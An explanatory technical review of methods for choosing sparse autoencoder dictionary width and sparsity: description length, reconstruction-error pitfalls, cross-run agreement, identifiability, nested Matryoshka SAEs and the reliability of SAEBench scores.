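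What remains still discourages some splitting. Suppose two features each occur on 10% of inputs. With one latent for each, encoding which features are present takes 0.938 bits per input. If the features are independent, adding a third latent for the pair raises this to 0.954 bits, even though it lowers L0. If their correlation is 0.5, the third latent lowers it to 0.837 bits, so splitting is worthwhile. The break-even correlation is about 0.16. For features that occur on 1% of inputs, it is about 0.017, so a latent for the pair can be worthwhile even when rare features are only weakly correlated. The post gives a similar rule of thumb: splitting usually isn't worthwhile when the correlation is below the features' frequency.

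Description length can also favour keeping a parent latent alongside its child, which L1 and L0 never do. If 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.573 bits. Encoding "animal" first, and "bird" only when an animal is present, takes 0.569 bits. The saving is under 1%, so other differences between two SAEs could easily outweigh it.

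To choose a width, the paper fixes an acceptable error and trains SAEs of different widths and sparsities that all reach it. It then rounds their latent values as coarsely as the error allows and picks the SAE that gives the shortest description. On images of handwritten digits, the chosen SAE was of intermediate width. Its latents looked like pen strokes, while narrower SAEs learned small fragments and wider ones learned nearly whole digits. The paper doesn't state the chosen SAE's exact width.

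The description also seemed to start getting longer at about the width where dead latents began to multiply, though the paper didn't test this systematically. If the pattern held more widely, it would be useful evidence that at least some latents die because they are surplus.

### When better reconstruction means worse features

Free energy and description length both measure fit by reconstruction error, which can favour the wrong dictionary if k, the number of latents allowed to be active, is too small. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. With only five active latents allowed, a trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. The trained SAE's error was lower because it mixed correlated features in each latent, so one active latent could partly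 represent several features.

A complexity penalty that depends only on J would not correct this, because it is the same for any two dictionaries of the same width. The researcher has to set k first. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest projecting each input onto every decoder direction, ranking the projections, and checking one some way down the ranking. Most features are absent from any one input, so this projection should be near zero unless the latents mix features. In the toy data, it was lowest when L0 was at its true value of 11. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way also gave the best results at detecting known properties of text. These experiments varied L0 at a fixed width, so whether the same measurement could identify the right width remains open.

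### Agreement between training runs

If the data determine a dictionary, two training runs started from different random weights should find the same one. There would be no reason to expect dead latents and arbitrary splits to match across runs. Agreement between runs could therefore indicate how much of a wide dictionary the data support, without any assumption about noise.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu measured agreement between dictionaries from two runs by taking each direction's highest cosine similarity to any direction in the other run and averaging. On a small network trained to do arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when the dictionaries agreed no better than random ones. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random directions. A researcher who stopped training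 when the loss flattened would wrongly conclude that the data supported almost none of the dictionary.

Longer training also removed the apparent effect of width on agreement. On one layer of Pythia-410M, Liu varied the dictionary size from 1.3 to 10 times the effective number of dimensions in the activations. With enough training, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level at every width. This is evidence against surplus latents taking arbitrary directions, which should have lowered average agreement as the dictionary widened.

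High agreement can also come from the training procedure. When Liu restarted dead latents, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level of runs without restarts. The jump may have occurred because restarts tend to point latents in both runs towards the same badly reconstructed inputs.

Even sparse autoencoders with identical dictionaries can encode the same input differently. For example, if four latents lie in a plane at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees and k = 2, an input at 45 degrees is an exact weighted sum of either the outer pair or the inner pair. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that a fixed dictionary can allow two equally accurate encoders that activate different latents, and cites Paulo and Belrose (2025) for evidence that this happens in practice.

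Nelson and colleagues show that the latent values become nearly unique if latents that occur together are close enough to perpendicular and occur in varied enough combinations. The first condition can be measured on a trained SAE and could serve as a limit on width, since a dictionary with many nearly parallel latents is more likely to violate it. But meeting the condition would show only that the description is stable, and a set of unnecessary splits could be stable too.

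### Nested dictionaries

Some designs avoid committing to one width by training the SAE to reconstruct its input at several, as Shi and colleagues note. A Matryoshka SAE does this with nested subsets of latents, which might be the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. The training loss sums the reconstruction errors from each subset.

The main benefit should be less absorption. If "dog" is among the first 1,000 latents and "labrador" is not, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct labradors without the "labrador" latent, so "dog" has to keep firing on them. This is consistent with *SAEBench*, which found that wider dictionaries became worse at isolating concepts, except in hierarchical designs. A single run also gives the reconstruction error at each nested width, so a researcher could apply any of the penalties above.

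The early latents in a Matryoshka SAE have to work at every level, so the full dictionary can't reconstruct better than the best ordinary SAE of the same width and sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs were also especially prone to dead latents at low L0 in *SynthSAEBench*. Nesting reduces the harm from choosing too large a width, because the dictionary still contains the coarse latents, but it doesn't estimate how many latents are needed. The researcher still has to choose the largest width and the number and sizes of the levels.

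### Choosing by benchmark score

A researcher can also train several SAEs and keep the one that scores best on tests of usefulness. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the tests in SAEBench, partly by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The spread of those scores shows how far apart two single scores must be before the difference can be attributed to the SAEs rather than the seeds.

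| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a property with one latent, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Detecting a property with one latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Changing one attribute without disturbing others (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Predicting when a latent fires from its description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a spurious association, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
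| Disrupting one class but not others, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests also failed in other ways. With 500 latents removed, their scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of levels, with three seeds each. The variants differed by more than chance on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Rankings from different measures correlated moderately for very different SAEs (0.44 on average) but hardly at all for similar ones (0.08).

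These SAEs differed in type, sparsity and number of levels, so the audit provides little direct evidence about width. But the differences between neighbouring widths are often just as small. For example, BeFOND's detection accuracy rose by only 1.8 percentage points when its dictionary grew 32-fold. If the noise was similar, only the test with 113 data sets, not the one with five, could confirm a gain of that size from single runs.
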